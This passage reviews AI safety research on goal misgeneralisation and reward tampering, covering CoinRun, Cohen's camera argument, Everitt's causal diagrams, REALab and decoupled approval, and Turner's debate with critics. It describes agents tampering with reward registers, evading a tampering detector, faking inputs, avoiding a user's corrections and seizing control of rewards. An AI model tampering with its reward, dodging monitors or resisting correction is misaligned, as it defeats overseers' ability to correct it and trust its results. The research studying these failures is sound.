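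When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was also enough for the agent to learn to find coins anywhere. A maze game required more variation. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner, and it learned to go to the corner. It still relied on location when they placed the cheese at random within a small region around the corner, and stopped only when that region was quite large.

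In another maze experiment, the agent was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line, so colour and shape always went together. At test time, it had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, and it went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Colour and shape had predicted reward equally well in training, so the preference for colour must have come from the network or the training method.

Langosco and colleagues also found that two networks trained on the same rewards can learn different proxies. Their agent had an "actor", which chose the moves, and a "critic", which estimated how much reward was still to come. The critic's estimates were highest near the wall at the end of the level, and the presence of a coin had no discernible effect on them. The experimenters then made the wall permeable. If the actor had shared the critic's target, it would have stopped at the wall or come back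 to it. Instead, all 114 times the actor reached the wall, it went straight through and kept moving right.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) examines how rare the separating cases have to be for this to happen. It calls a level *distinguishing* if some policy that is perfect for the proxy goal does substantially worse than the best possible on the true goal. If returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and a share α of training levels are distinguishing, a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level and nothing on the others, so its average loss is at most α. If training can stop at any policy within ε of the best score, and α is no larger than ε, it could stop at one that fully pursues the proxy. In the example of the faulty tests, α is 0.02, so training that gets within 0.02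 of the best possible score might still produce an agent that insists on correct repairs. The theorem shows that this outcome is possible but does not establish how likely it is.

They then varied α from 0.001% to 10% in three small maze games. With standard training, agents in two of the games pursued the wrong goal until about 10% of the levels were distinguishing. In the third, 1% was enough to prevent this. These results and the 2% in CoinRun suggest that no single threshold applies to every task.

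Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested a remedy in which an adversary picks the training levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable score, so that rare distinguishing levels come up more often. They prove that an ideal version of this prevents goal misgeneralisation. The practical versions usually beat standard training, but in one game an adversary with poor estimates of the best achievable score did worse. The method also assumes that the reward is correct on the distinguishing levels. This assumption fails when the choice is between doing a task and satisfying its grader, because the grader is wrong in the cases that separate the two. Showing the agent more of those cases would teach it to satisfy the grader.

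None of these games tests the later links in the reward process. The coin and the right-hand end of the level are both in the game, upstream of the score, and nothing suggests that the agents had any notion of a score. However, the experiments do refute step 4 as a general principle, since two targets that coincided perfectly in training led to different behaviour soon afterwards.

### What reward data cannot identify

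More data of the same kind would not have helped the CoinRun agent. Researchers had already found a version of this problem in *inverse reinforcement learning*, where a program watches somebody act and tries to infer the reward function behind the behaviour. Langosco and colleagues draw the comparison using a distinction from Amin and Singh. Some pairs of reward functions always favour the same behaviour, such as when one is exactly double the other. Others agree on everything observed so far but would favour different behaviour elsewhere. The coin and the right-hand end of the level differ in this second, more serious way.

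Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much various sorts of data leave open, even in unlimited amounts. Let f(R) be the data that a reward function R would generate, and g(R) whatever one wants to work out from it, such as the best policy. The ambiguity in the data is harmless if, for any two reward functions,

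f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

This is the premise missing from step 4, if f(R) stands for the rewards in training and g(R) for behaviour afterwards.

Among the most informative data they consider is the exact return of every complete course of events that could follow from the starting situation. Even this leaves two things open. One is *potential shaping*. Let Φ be any function that assigns a number to each state, with 0 for the starting states and for any state that ends the episode, and define

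R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where action a leads from state s to state s′. When one adds up the discounted rewards of an episode, the amount added on entering each state cancels the amount subtracted on leaving it. The return is unchanged, and so is the best policy.

The training data also don't determine the reward for any event that cannot happen in the training environment. If the sandbox prevents a coding agent from reaching the stored rewards, then editing them could have any value. A reward function that rewards only repaired programs and one that also rewards editing the stored numbers fit the training data equally well. They would give different results once a new environment made the edit possible.

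A smaller change in the environment can be enough if the data show only the expected reward of each action, as when one infers rewards by watching an expert. Suppose that in training an action leads to outcome X or outcome Y with equal probability. One reward function gives 0 to both outcomes, and another gives 100 to X and −100 to Y, so the expected reward is 0 under both. If the action always leads to X after deployment, it is worth 0 under the first function and 100 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that one can choose any values for the actions whose consequences have changed and construct a reward function that produces them while still matching the expected rewards in training. This result does not hold if rewards depend only on the state and the action, and not on the outcome.

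They find that the ambiguity in most kinds of data does no harm when the environment stays the same and the aim is only to find an optimal policy. Step 4 therefore holds under some conditions, but these exclude the new situations in dispute. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends part of this work to environments with continuous states and actions. There too, the reward is identifiable only up to potential shaping and changes to events that have zero probability under the optimal policy.

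These theorems describe what an ideal observer could infer, not which target a network will learn. A network has to act in a new situation even if the data don't determine the target, as the CoinRun agent did when it ran to the right.

### Means mistaken for ends

Langosco and colleagues also tested a case where one target was a means to the other, using a maze with keys and locked chests. The agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When the experimenters tested the agent with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half the keys were now useless.

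The grader can also confuse means with ends. Developers often train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of examples, and people choose partly based on later effects. Somebody who picks vegetables over ice cream may dislike vegetables but want to be healthy. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows how bad the results can be when a learned reward confuses what people want for its own sake with what they want as a step towards something else.

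They write r for the true reward of a state and V for its *value*, roughly the future reward that a person can expect from there. A learned reward r̂ *conflates* the two if, apart from a change of scale or a constant, it equals

(1 − β) r + βV

for some β above 0 and up to 1. Their main example has three states. A "common" state has reward 0, and an agent that tries to leave it succeeds with a small probability ε at each step. It then reaches an "instrumental" state with reward −1, where it can stay or move on. Moving on leads to the "terminal goal", with a large reward M, and from there back to the common state.

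If M = 20 and ε = 0.01, an agent that always moves on spends about 100 steps in the common state for every visit to the goal. It earns 20 at the goal and −1 in the instrumental state, for a total of 19 every 102 steps, or about 0.19 a step, which is the best possible. Suppose the learned reward is right except that it gives the instrumental state 1 instead of −1, because people like to see the agent get there. By the learned reward, moving on earns 21 every 102 steps, or about 0.21 a step, but staying in the instrumental state earns 1 a step. The agent therefore stays there forever, and its true reward is −1 a step, the worst possible.

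Marklund and colleagues prove that in this environment any fixed degree of conflation, however slight, has the same effect if M is large enough and ε small enough. They also prove that a common method of reward learning can produce the problem. The method assumes that people judge a short stretch of behaviour only by the rewards within it. If people also consider the value of the state where it ends, and compare single steps from the same starting state, then with unlimited data the learned reward is V plus a constant.

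This is consistent with potential shaping being harmless, even though shaping also rewards an agent for getting closer to its goal. Shaping adds the change in potential from one state to the next, so an agent gains nothing by going back and forth, whereas a conflated reward gives the agent reward for every moment it spends in a promising state.

Marklund and colleagues expect the danger where highly rewarding states are hard to revisit and promising states that yield little true reward are easy to revisit. They point to an agent that Ibarz and colleagues trained in 2018 on the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* with a reward learned from people. The agent had to climb a ladder on its way to a key, but the learned reward was high at the top of the ladder, so the agent stayed there and never finished the level. Unlike the agent that hoarded keys, this one was doing exactly what its reward model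 scored highly, because the reward model itself scored a means as if it were an end.

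## Planning agents and the incentive to tamper with reward

The agent that stayed at the top of the ladder had learned by trial and error which situations scored well, and nothing suggests that it had learned where its scores came from. A *model-based* agent instead uses its experience to learn a model that predicts the observations and rewards each plan would produce, and then carries out the plan with the highest predicted reward. To make these predictions, it has to form some view about what in the world determines its reward. Which link in the reward process it pursues depends on which explanation of its past rewards it adopts.

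### The box and the camera

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that an advanced agent of this kind would settle on an explanation that gives it a reason to interfere with the reward process. Michael Cohen described their main example in an interview on the Hear This Idea podcast, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. The example assumes away the difficulty of measuring what people want by imagining a magic box that always displays an accurate measure, between 0 and 1, of how good the world is. The developers point a camera at the box, a character-recognition program turns the image into a number, and the agent receives that number as its reward.

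At least two hypotheses explain every reward the agent has received so far. The *distal* (far) hypothesis is that reward equals the number on the box, and the *proximal* (near) hypothesis is that it equals the number the camera sees. An agent that believed the distal hypothesis would try to improve the world, while one that believed the proximal hypothesis could expect just as much reward from holding a card with a 1 on it in front of the lens.

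The agent can find out which hypothesis is right by trying the card once. If the box shows 0.6, the reward should be 0.6 under the distal hypothesis and 1 under the proximal one. The agent receives 1, because its reward comes through the camera, and this refutes the distal hypothesis. No experiment can refute the proximal hypothesis instead, because the agent learns what satisfies its designers only from the rewards they send, and so nothing it observes can rule out that sending the reward was itself what satisfied them.

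Cohen notes that the camera hypothesis is one of a class of proximal hypotheses. Reward might instead equal the number that passes down a wire after the character recognition, or the value in some memory cell. The same reasoning applies to each neighbouring pair of signals in the chain. An agent that put a false number on the wire, for example, would find that its reward followed the wire and not the camera. Experiments can therefore only move the agent's belief later in the chain, up to the point where reward enters its data. They move it no further because the agents in this theory are designed to maximise received reward. The argument gives no reason to think they would care about advantages or changes to their own weights.

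### What the argument assumes

The argument rests on six assumptions, which Cohen defends one by one in an essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. In slightly simplified form they are:

1. An advanced agent forms hypotheses about an unknown environment at least as well as people do.
2. It probably understands the costs and benefits of learning, and plans rationally in the light of them.
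3. It probably has no large initial bias against the proximal hypothesis.
4. An experiment that separates the two hypotheses is possible, and cheap according to both.
5. If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, it is probably possible for an agent with a rich enough range of actions.
6. An advanced agent can probably beat a weaker player in any game that it is possible to win.

The first four assumptions lead to the test with the card. Suppose the agent gives the proximal hypothesis a probability p, expects control of the camera to raise its reward by g at every step, and has H steps left. Finding out whether the hypothesis is true is then worth roughly p × g × H. If p is 0.001, g is 0.4 and H is 100,000, that comes to 40 units of reward. A one-step test can lose the agent at most 1 unit, so the agent should run it, even though it thinks the proximal hypothesis is very unlikely.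 If the agent cares only about its next five rewards, the value falls to 0.002 and the test is not worth running. Cohen therefore treats *myopic* agents, which maximise only the next few rewards, as an exception to assumption 4.

Assumptions 5 and 6 extend the conclusion from tampering to seizing power. People who saw the card would take it away, so an agent with long-term plans would have a reason to secure the camera against anyone who might interfere. This extension makes the conclusion alarming, but the claim about which link the agent comes to pursue needs only the first four assumptions.

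Whether assumption 3 holds depends on the agent's environment. For a program that has only seen chess boards, "reward comes from winning" is a far simpler theory than one that includes Earth, a computer that simulates chess and a memory cell that records the result. Cohen expects such a program never to seriously consider the second theory. An agent that already has to understand cameras and computers to do its job has to learn little more to represent the proximal hypothesis, and Cohen thinks most economically useful agents will be of this kind.

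One of the interviewers asked whether developers could teach the agent the difference by holding paper in front of the camera a few times during training. Cohen imagined a button that tells the agent to disregard its reward whenever the paper is there. The proximal hypothesis could still fit with a small amendment, that reward equals whatever the camera sees while nobody is pressing the button. As with the coding agent's faulty tests, extra cases that separate the hypotheses help only if they come with the right reward, and these come with none. Cohen acknowledged that enough amendments might make the proximal hypothesis so complicated that an agent would ignore it, and wanted people to investigate this.

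### Whether trained policies plan in this way

Cohen and colleagues analyse an idealised agent that maximises predicted reward. A language model trained with policy gradients is not built to be such an agent, and Turner's objection that trained agents do not optimise reward applies to it directly.

Cohen replies that an agent can succeed at some tasks only by deliberately optimising reward. For example, an agent might play a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to guess in the first few rounds what raises the score, test its guesses, and spend the remaining rounds on whatever worked. Cohen counts this strategy as optimising reward, whatever else it might be called, and expects an agent that has found it effective in new games to discover that it works elsewhere too.

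Cohen's reply is convincing about the score on the screen, but less so about later links in the reward process. The agent sees the score while it plays, but it may never see the number that multiplies the gradient. Training on many games would favour a policy that looks for the visible score and raises it, whether or not the policy modelled what happens afterwards. In the interview, Cohen defines reward as an observation that the algorithm treats as evidence about its goal, and the argument works for reward in that sense. In a forum comment, however, Cohen says the rival hypotheses concern which events "lead to reinforcement", which is a different measurement point. The coding agent's nearest equivalent to a visible score is the output of the tests it runs for itself, so Cohen's reply gives more reason to expect it to pursue passing tests than the stored number.

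An agent may also form a hypothesis about reward without acting on it. A pharmacist may know how a drug would stimulate the brain's reward centres and have no wish to take it. Cohen answers such comparisons by pointing out that people are not pure reinforcement learners. Evolution gave them instincts, such as sexual attraction, that do not come from past rewards, so their indifference to dopamine is weak evidence about an agent whose goals all come from reward. That is a fair reply, but a language model isn't a pure reinforcement learner either, since it learns to imitate human text before it receives any reward. Cohen concedes something close to this in the essay, writing that penalties for straying from imitated human behaviour, which developers already use for other reasons, might make assumption 2 fail for some advanced agents. Cohen expects these penalties to become much less useful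 once reinforcement learning is generally superhuman.

Even a system that plans may not judge its plans by reward. The post *Reward Function Design* points out that in *actor-critic* systems, like the CoinRun agent, complex plans generally depend on the critic's estimate of future reward, not on the actual reward function. The estimate and the actual reward will differ in unfamiliar situations. For example, if the agent has never covered the camera, the critic might give a plan to do so a low value even though it would earn the maximum reward.

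### Reading an incentive from a diagram

Everitt and colleagues take the agent's aim as given and work out its incentives from a *causal influence diagram*. In this graph, a square node is a decision the agent makes, a diamond is a quantity it maximises, and a circle is anything else that matters. A solid arrow means that one thing can affect another. A dotted arrow into a square shows what the agent knows when it makes that decision.

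One can find the agent's possible instrumental goals by following the arrows. The agent can have a reason to influence X only if some path leads from one of its decisions through X to a diamond. If every path from X to a diamond passes through the agent's own later decisions, the only reason to influence X is to make it a better source of information. A diagram can rule out an incentive but can't establish that one exists, because an arrow shows only that an effect is possible. For instance, an agent has no reason to alter a reward function that already gives every state the maximum reward.

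Let A₁ be the agent's first action, S₂ the state of the world that follows, Θ₂ the settings of the reward function at that moment, and R₂ the reward. Two paths lead from the action to the reward:

A₁ → S₂ → R₂

A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂

The designers want the agent to earn its reward along the upper path, by changing the world. The lower path makes *reward-function tampering* a possible instrumental goal, because the agent could earn more by changing how the software computes reward. Everitt and colleagues mention a bug in some versions of a Super Mario game that lets a player run arbitrary code through a particular sequence of moves. A capable agent could use this bug to set the score directly.

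Usually the reward function has no direct access to the state of the world, and works from an observation O₂, such as a camera image. This adds a path through the settings of the sensor, Φ₂:

A₁ → Φ₂ → O₂ → R₂

*Input tampering* means using this path to feed the reward function misleading information. In one of Everitt and colleagues' examples, a self-driving car stops driving after it finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived. Ring and Orseau studied an early version of the idea in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, a "delusion box" that lets an agent modify its own inputs in any way. Putting the card in front of Cohen's camera is also input tampering.

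### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the theory with an agent that moves around a grid and pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. At each step its reward is

R = Θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area)

The designers intend Θ_diamond to be 1 and Θ_rock to be −1. The values start the other way round by mistake, so the agent earns reward for rocks. Two squares of the grid represent these settings, and stepping on one switches its value between 1 and −1. The user stands on another square and restores the intended values whenever the agent passes.

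Suppose there is one rock and one diamond. If the agent leaves the settings alone, it can earn at most 1 per step, by pushing in the rock. If it first switches Θ_diamond to 1, it can push in both and earn 2 per step. A standard agent maximises the reward it will actually receive, so it tampers. Under the intended function, the result is worth 1 − 1 = 0.

*Current-reward-function optimisation*, an idea that Everitt and colleagues trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber, changes what the agent maximises. At time k the agent still predicts future states of the world, but it scores all of them with the reward function in force at time k. The sum to be maximised changes from

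Σ R(S_t ; Θ_t) to Σ R(S_t ; Θ_k)

where t runs over the future steps. The future settings Θ_t no longer appear in the sum, so changing them cannot raise it directly. In the example, the plan to switch Θ_diamond ends with a rock and a diamond in the goal area. The present function scores that outcome as 1 − 1 = 0, while pushing in the rock alone scores 1. The agent therefore leaves the switch alone. It could make its future self delighted with diamonds, but it judges that future by its present standards, and by those standards diamonds are bad.

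How the agent treats the user depends on how it predicts its own later behaviour. If it passes the user, the user will correct the settings, and after that the agent will collect the diamond, which the present function scores as −1. An agent that accounts for this will take a detour to avoid the user. It has an incentive to preserve its reward function but not to change it. Everitt and colleagues describe another version that plans as if it will always pursue its present function. The correction then doesn't affect its plans, so it neither avoids the user nor touches the switches.

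Not tampering does not make either version safe, because both will collect rocks until the user corrects the mistake. The result also requires that the reward function depend only on the state of the world and not itself affect the world. If other agents could inspect the reward function, for example, an agent might change it to convince them that it would cooperate.

Everitt and colleagues also consider an agent whose measurement point is the intended reward itself. This agent treats the designers' intention as an unknown fact and the user's behaviour as evidence about it. No action can change the intention, so the diagram contains no path for tampering with it. If the agent knows the user is trustworthy, it goes to the user as soon as it can to find out whether to collect rocks or diamonds. But somebody has to specify in advance how the user's behaviour relates to the intention, because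 the agent never observes the intended reward and so cannot learn this from data. An incentive to gather information can also be dangerous, and Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that forcibly interrogates the user.

### Faked inputs

Judging the future by the present reward function does not prevent input tampering. In another version of the grid, the agent sees only four nearby squares, and its reward depends on the diamonds it sees in the goal area. It can add a fake diamond to its view by visiting a special square. It earns the most by covering all four squares of its view with fakes and then walking to the goal. The present reward function does not penalize this plan, because fake and real diamonds are identical in the function's input.

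One remedy is to apply the reward function to the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its observations. If the agent has a good model of its surroundings, taping the pictures to its own lens will not make it believe that there are diamonds behind them. Everitt and colleagues show that such an agent has no incentive to corrupt its own model, provided that it plans as if it would keep using its present one. But the reward function has to interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, or the agent could seek out beliefs that the function misreads. The paper leaves the question of how to design or train such a function to future experiments.

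Cohen is sceptical of the whole approach, and argues in the essay that function tampering is a "phantom" problem for model-based agents. An agent that already has its reward function as a piece of code has no reason to include that code in its model of the world, and so would never think of changing it. The real danger would then be tampering with the reward function's inputs, and Cohen says Everitt and colleagues' remedy for that works only if the designers can give the agent a perfect model of its environment. This seems too strong, since Everitt and colleagues allow for agents that learn their model. But their remedy does require a reward function that can interpret the beliefs of a system more capable than its designers, which may be about as hard as providing a perfect model.

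### REALab

In 2020, researchers at DeepMind began using neural networks to test incentives to tamper with reward. An ordinary simulation delivers reward through a channel that the agent cannot tamper with. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato et al., 2020) removed that channel and put the reward inside the simulated world, where the agent could interfere with it.

A typical *register* in REALab consists of two blocks on the floor of a three-dimensional room, and the distance between them represents a number. To record a reward of 1, the software places the second block one unit from the original position of the first. If the agent then carries the first block 20 units directly away from the second, the register reads 21. At the next step the software moves the second block to record a reward of 0, but the register reads 20 because the first block is still out of place. If the agent had moved the second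 block instead, it would have corrupted only one reading, because the software repositions that block at the next step.

The experimenters could therefore compare the *true feedback*, which the software wrote to the register, with the *observed feedback*, which the agent read from it. These two signals are adjacent in the reward process.

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) reported the main results. In its primary task, small apples in a large room were worth 1 point each. A large apple behind a locked door was worth 10 points but ended the episode, so the best strategy was to collect the small apples first. The paper counted an episode as tampering if the true and observed feedback ever differed by more than 10.

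An agent trained in the standard way on observed reward tampered in 78% of episodes and averaged only 1.0 point of true reward. It went straight to the blocks and carried them around, ignoring the apples. An agent with the usual secure reward channel averaged 14.8 points and disturbed the registers in 6% of episodes, although it gained nothing by doing so.

Uesato and colleagues then tried to penalise tampering by training a network to detect it. They subtracted a penalty from the reward when the network's output indicated possible tampering, and ended the episode when the indication was strong. The detector caught every episode of tampering by a standard agent that was not used in its training. But the penalty made the detector part of the reward process, and an agent trained against it learned to evade it by turning back and forth between the two blocks and moving each a little at a time.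 This agent tampered in 84% of episodes, and in 46% it did so without triggering the detector's cut-off.

### Decoupled approval

Their own method changes both what the feedback measures and which action it reinforces. A supervisor gives each proposed action an approval score that accounts for its long-term consequences, so the agent can be completely myopic and favour the action with the highest approval. The agent then has no reason to spend several steps preparing to tamper, but it still has a reason to tamper when a single action is enough, because that action could raise its own score.

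*Decoupling* deals with the remaining incentive. At each step the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one of them, a, and asks the supervisor about the other, the query k. The learner then uses the score to reinforce k and not a:

change in θ ∝ d̃ × ∇ log π(k | s)

where d̃ is the possibly corrupted score. If the agent tampers, the false score reinforces whatever it happened to ask about, which is unrelated to the tampering.

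Suppose there are two actions, "work", with an approval of 1, and "tamper", with an approval of 0. Tampering adds 10 to whatever score is in the register, and the policy chooses each action half the time. In standard training, work earns 1 and tampering earns 0 + 10 = 10, so the update favours tampering. With decoupling, the agent tampers in half of the steps whichever action it asks about, so both scores rise by 5 on average. Queries about work then receive 6 and queries about tampering receive 5, a difference of 1, which is the same as without corruption.

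Uesato and colleagues prove the general result assuming that corruption adds the same amount to the score of every possible query. On average, the error then contributes the expected corruption multiplied by the expected value of ∇ log π(k | s). The second factor is always zero because the action probabilities sum to 1.

They tested the method with policy gradients and with Q-learning, which learns a value for each action instead of adjusting the policy directly. A network previously trained with the secure reward served as the supervisor and did not penalise tampering.

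| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, reward from registers | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Myopic approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Myopic approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Standard, secure reward | 6% | 14.8 |

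Most of the improvement came from the switch to myopic approval. Without decoupling, the agent gathered apples as intended until its route took it next to a register, which it then picked up. Decoupling reduced tampering further with both learning methods, and with policy gradients it lowered the rate to that of the agent that had nothing to gain from tampering. Each figure is an average over only two training runs. The runs differed little, except for the standard agents trained on the registers, whose tampering rates varied by about 20 percentage points.

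These experiments show how the choice of measurement point affects the behaviour that training reinforces, but they reveal less about motives. The standard agent may have valued a high reading, or it may only have acquired a habit of carrying blocks because high readings had followed. It was also not a planner of the kind Cohen describes, since it learned values for its actions from experience. Tampering can evidently emerge in an agent that does not reason about the origin of its reward, as long as exploration leads to some tampering and the agent learns from the corrupted reward.

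The guarantee is also narrow. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that many realistic kinds of corruption do not affect all queries equally. An agent that persuaded its supervisor to approve of tampering would raise the score for the query about tampering in particular, and decoupling would not cancel the effect. Supervisors must also be able to foresee the long-term results of an action, and Cohen's essay argues against this whole family of methods on that ground. According to the essay, if people have to say how promising each action is, the agent ends up doing roughly what a careful human would have done and is no more capable than a system trained to imitate one.

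The blog post *Existential risks from AI?* (2024) recounts that Cohen and co-authors later argued in the journal *Science* for a ban on certain uses of AI, partly because a sufficiently capable reinforcement learner could take control of its rewards. Experimenters no longer need simulated blocks to study tampering, since language models can now edit the tests that grade them. MONA uses the same kind of myopic approval as the REALab agents, but without the separate query. It can therefore discourage an agent from preparing over several steps to tamper, but an action that corrupts its own score could still be reinforced.

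## What makes one target more likely to be learned than another

Cohen's planning agent comes to pursue the last signal before its data because its designers built it to maximise the reward it receives. Nobody builds that aim into a language model, so if two targets earn the model the same reward, something else must determine which one it learns. Researchers disagree about what that is. It might be what the system can observe, what it learns first, how many tasks one goal can cover, how much reasoning the goal requires, or what the system was like before reinforcement learning began.

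### What the system can observe

Ngo first objected that reward is an abstract concept, remote from anything the system observes. Later in the same thread, Ngo explained that a policy decides what to do from rich inputs such as text and video, and that reward does not appear in those inputs during an episode. Goals about observable things should therefore be easier to learn, just as caring about children is easier to learn than caring about genes.

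Christiano thought Ngo had asserted this more than argued for it. Training data are all that an AI system observes, and reward looks like another kind of data with a central role. Developers may also train the system to predict reward, which would make it hard to call reward remote from the network. Christiano also rejected the comparison with genes, because a capable model will understand reward during training, whereas people knew nothing of genes while evolution shaped them. A closer comparison would be between wanting children in one's lifetime and wanting a legacy after death. People want both, though nobody observes their own legacy. Cotra also found reward a natural concept, and estimated about a 50% chance that a system would come to care about some version of it.

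Christiano's point about prediction depends on the algorithm. PPO trains a critic to forecast the return, but GRPO has no critic. Even when a system has a critic, its forecasts need not guide the part that acts. In CoinRun, the actor ran straight through the wall to which its critic assigned the highest value. The point about understanding is stronger for language models, which are trained on text about rewards and graders long before they receive any reward, though a system can learn about a signal without pursuing it.

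Ngo's argument also applies to the individual links in the chain. The coding agent sees the output of the tests it runs, but never the stored number, the advantage or the update. If observability matters, the agent is more likely to learn to pursue passing tests than anything later in the chain.

*Reward button alignment*, by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, describes how changing what an AI sees could change its target. It considers a future AI that learns roughly as Byrnes thinks the brain does. The developers connect its reward function to a button on a wall and let it watch by video as somebody presses the button. Byrnes expects that after a few presses the AI will want people to press the button, because the press is conspicuous and reliably comes just before the reward. Telling the AI about the button would not have this effect, just as people become addicted to drugs by taking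 them, not by hearing about them. Suppose the developers instead hide the button and pause the AI after it sends an email. They read the email, choose a reward, and restart the AI. From the AI's point of view, the reward arrives as the email goes out, so it comes to find sending a good email satisfying in itself.

A commenter doubted that even a visible button would lead an AI to want simply that the button be pressed. The AI might instead seek the internal state that a press causes, or a more extreme state that no press could produce. Byrnes replied that some wrong generalisations would correct themselves. If the AI came to want people to press other red buttons, it would see them pressed and get no reward. But this can correct only the mistakes that the AI acts on while its developers are still rewarding it.

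When a system notices several events before the reward, it may treat the earlier ones as means. A character in Byrnes's *Self-dialogue: Do behaviorist rewards make scheming AGIs?* imagines a machine that hands out a cookie whenever something random happens, such as a cloud passing overhead. People who used the machine would want the cookies, so if they could open it safely, they would take them and ignore the clouds. The character concludes that an AI would seize a reward button in the same way. So the most likely target for a system that understands the order of events may be the last thing it notices before the reward. For the coding agent, this is the test output, unless the agent has also formed a view about how somebody will score it.

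### What it learns first

Another participant in Ngo's thread argued from timing. When a system chooses an action, the reward for it does not exist yet, but features of the situation such as "the finish line straight ahead" or "my opponent is in check" do, and they influence the choice. Training should therefore strengthen motives connected with these features early on. Later the system may learn to predict reward accurately, and reward may be a slightly better guide than its existing goals. But by then it already cares about finish lines, so it has no reason to replace that goal with reward and some reason to resist the change. Reward would become the goal first only if the system learned to base its choices on accurate forecasts of reward before it had learned much else.

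Ngo similarly thinks that a system that discovers how training works can more easily adopt high reward as a means to its existing goals than as an end, because terminal goals should stay fairly stable as new information comes in, whereas plans change quickly. Ngo did not rule out that reward might gradually become an end in itself.

The timing argument works better for a racing game than for the coding agent. The player can see the finish line when choosing a move, but when the agent edits a file, the passed tests and the score are both in the future, so it can act only on forecasts of them. The bug report and the faulty code already exist. Timing may therefore favour habits of careful repair over any goal concerning results, but it does little to favour one result over another. Pretraining complicates the order further, since a language model has the concept of a grader before its first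 rewarded episode.

Whether an early goal persists depends on whether competing goals earn equal reward. In the toy model from Geodesic, when two motives are equally rewarded, the one that starts out more likely keeps becoming more likely, which supports the idea that early goals last. But if one motive earns even slightly more reward, training in that model eventually converges on it, no matter how rare it was at the start.

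### Turner's argument

Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* is the best-known argument against expecting trained systems to want reward. He calls an agent a *reward optimizer* if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. This definition is behavioural, so an agent could meet it without explicitly representing reward.

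Turner's main example is a person who goes out for pizza with friends. The first bite releases reward in the brain, and the brain strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to it, such as "the pizza shop is nearby" and "it'll be fun to hang out with my friends". These thoughts are about pizza and friends, and the person becomes more likely to act on them. Reward does not create a thought about reward if the person was not already having one. If the person had been thinking "this pizza is going to be so rewarding", the brain would strengthen that thought too, which Turner describes as one direct route to becoming a reward optimizer.

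The word "reward" suggests something pleasant, so Turner proposes replacing it with "cognition-updater". In the trash-collecting robot example, the trainer might give reward by pressing a button. The robot may learn that the button changes its policy, but this gives it no motive to press the button, because past training strengthened its thoughts about trash, not about the button. One objection is that early in training the robot could happen to think "if putting trash away leads to reward, do it", and that training would then strengthen this thought. Turner answers that a robot in a blue room could just as easily think "if putting trash away leads to a blue wall, do it", and asks why anyone would consider either possibility.

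Turner disputes the common inference that because training selects systems for high reward, it will produce systems that want reward. Turner points out that evolution selected animals for genetic fitness without producing animals that aim at it. Also, if an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then selecting for reward equally selects for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects. Christiano had used this kind of perfect correlation to ask whether the choice of target matters, while Turner uses it to argue that selection gives no special reason to expect a system to learn to pursue reward over the other targets.

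Turner adds that a clever agent would protect the goal it already had. An agent that cares about putting trash away would decide not to press the button, because it can see that it would then come to care about the button and leave the trash where it is. Some learning algorithms are guaranteed by theorems to find the policy that earns the most reward, but only if the agent keeps trying everything. Turner writes that if these theorems applied to people, anyone could be forced to cross the world for cocaine.

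Turner later narrowed the argument. Turner had first written that policy-gradient training reinforces whatever computations came before the reward. A November 2022 correction withdrew this as a general claim, and Turner now writes that reward makes certain kinds of actions more likely in certain kinds of situations. A September 2023 note limits the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods such as PPO. Turner also writes in the essay that he had not yet analysed training that starts from a pretrained language model.

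### The replies to Turner

In the comments, Christiano rejected the assumption of a tie with the same argument as in the exchange with Ngo. Graders make mistakes, so a system that aims at reward usually earns more of it than one that aims at the task, which is a strong reason to expect gradient descent to favour aiming at reward. Christiano also doubted the claim that training can never lead a system to think about reward if it does not already do so. By that logic, GPT-3 would have kept tracking statistical associations between words and never started to use their meanings.

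Turner replied that training builds the features a task requires. To get through a maze, a network has to tell exits from walls, but it does not need to represent the register that holds its reward. This argument is convincing when the maze's rewards are accurate. With a faulty grader, a network gets more reward if it represents what the grader will accept, so the task does require something like that feature, though it still doesn't require a representation of the register.

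Turner also described an agent that had always earned a reward of 1 for getting a raspberry and now faces a maze with a blueberry worth 100. If the agent foresees that getting the blueberry would make it want blueberries, it can stay out of the maze and so never be trained to want them. One commenter objected that an agent able to predict how rewards will change it can also predict the rewards, and would go for the blueberry. Another pointed out that efficient planners judge plans by a learned estimate of value, which may not match the reward.

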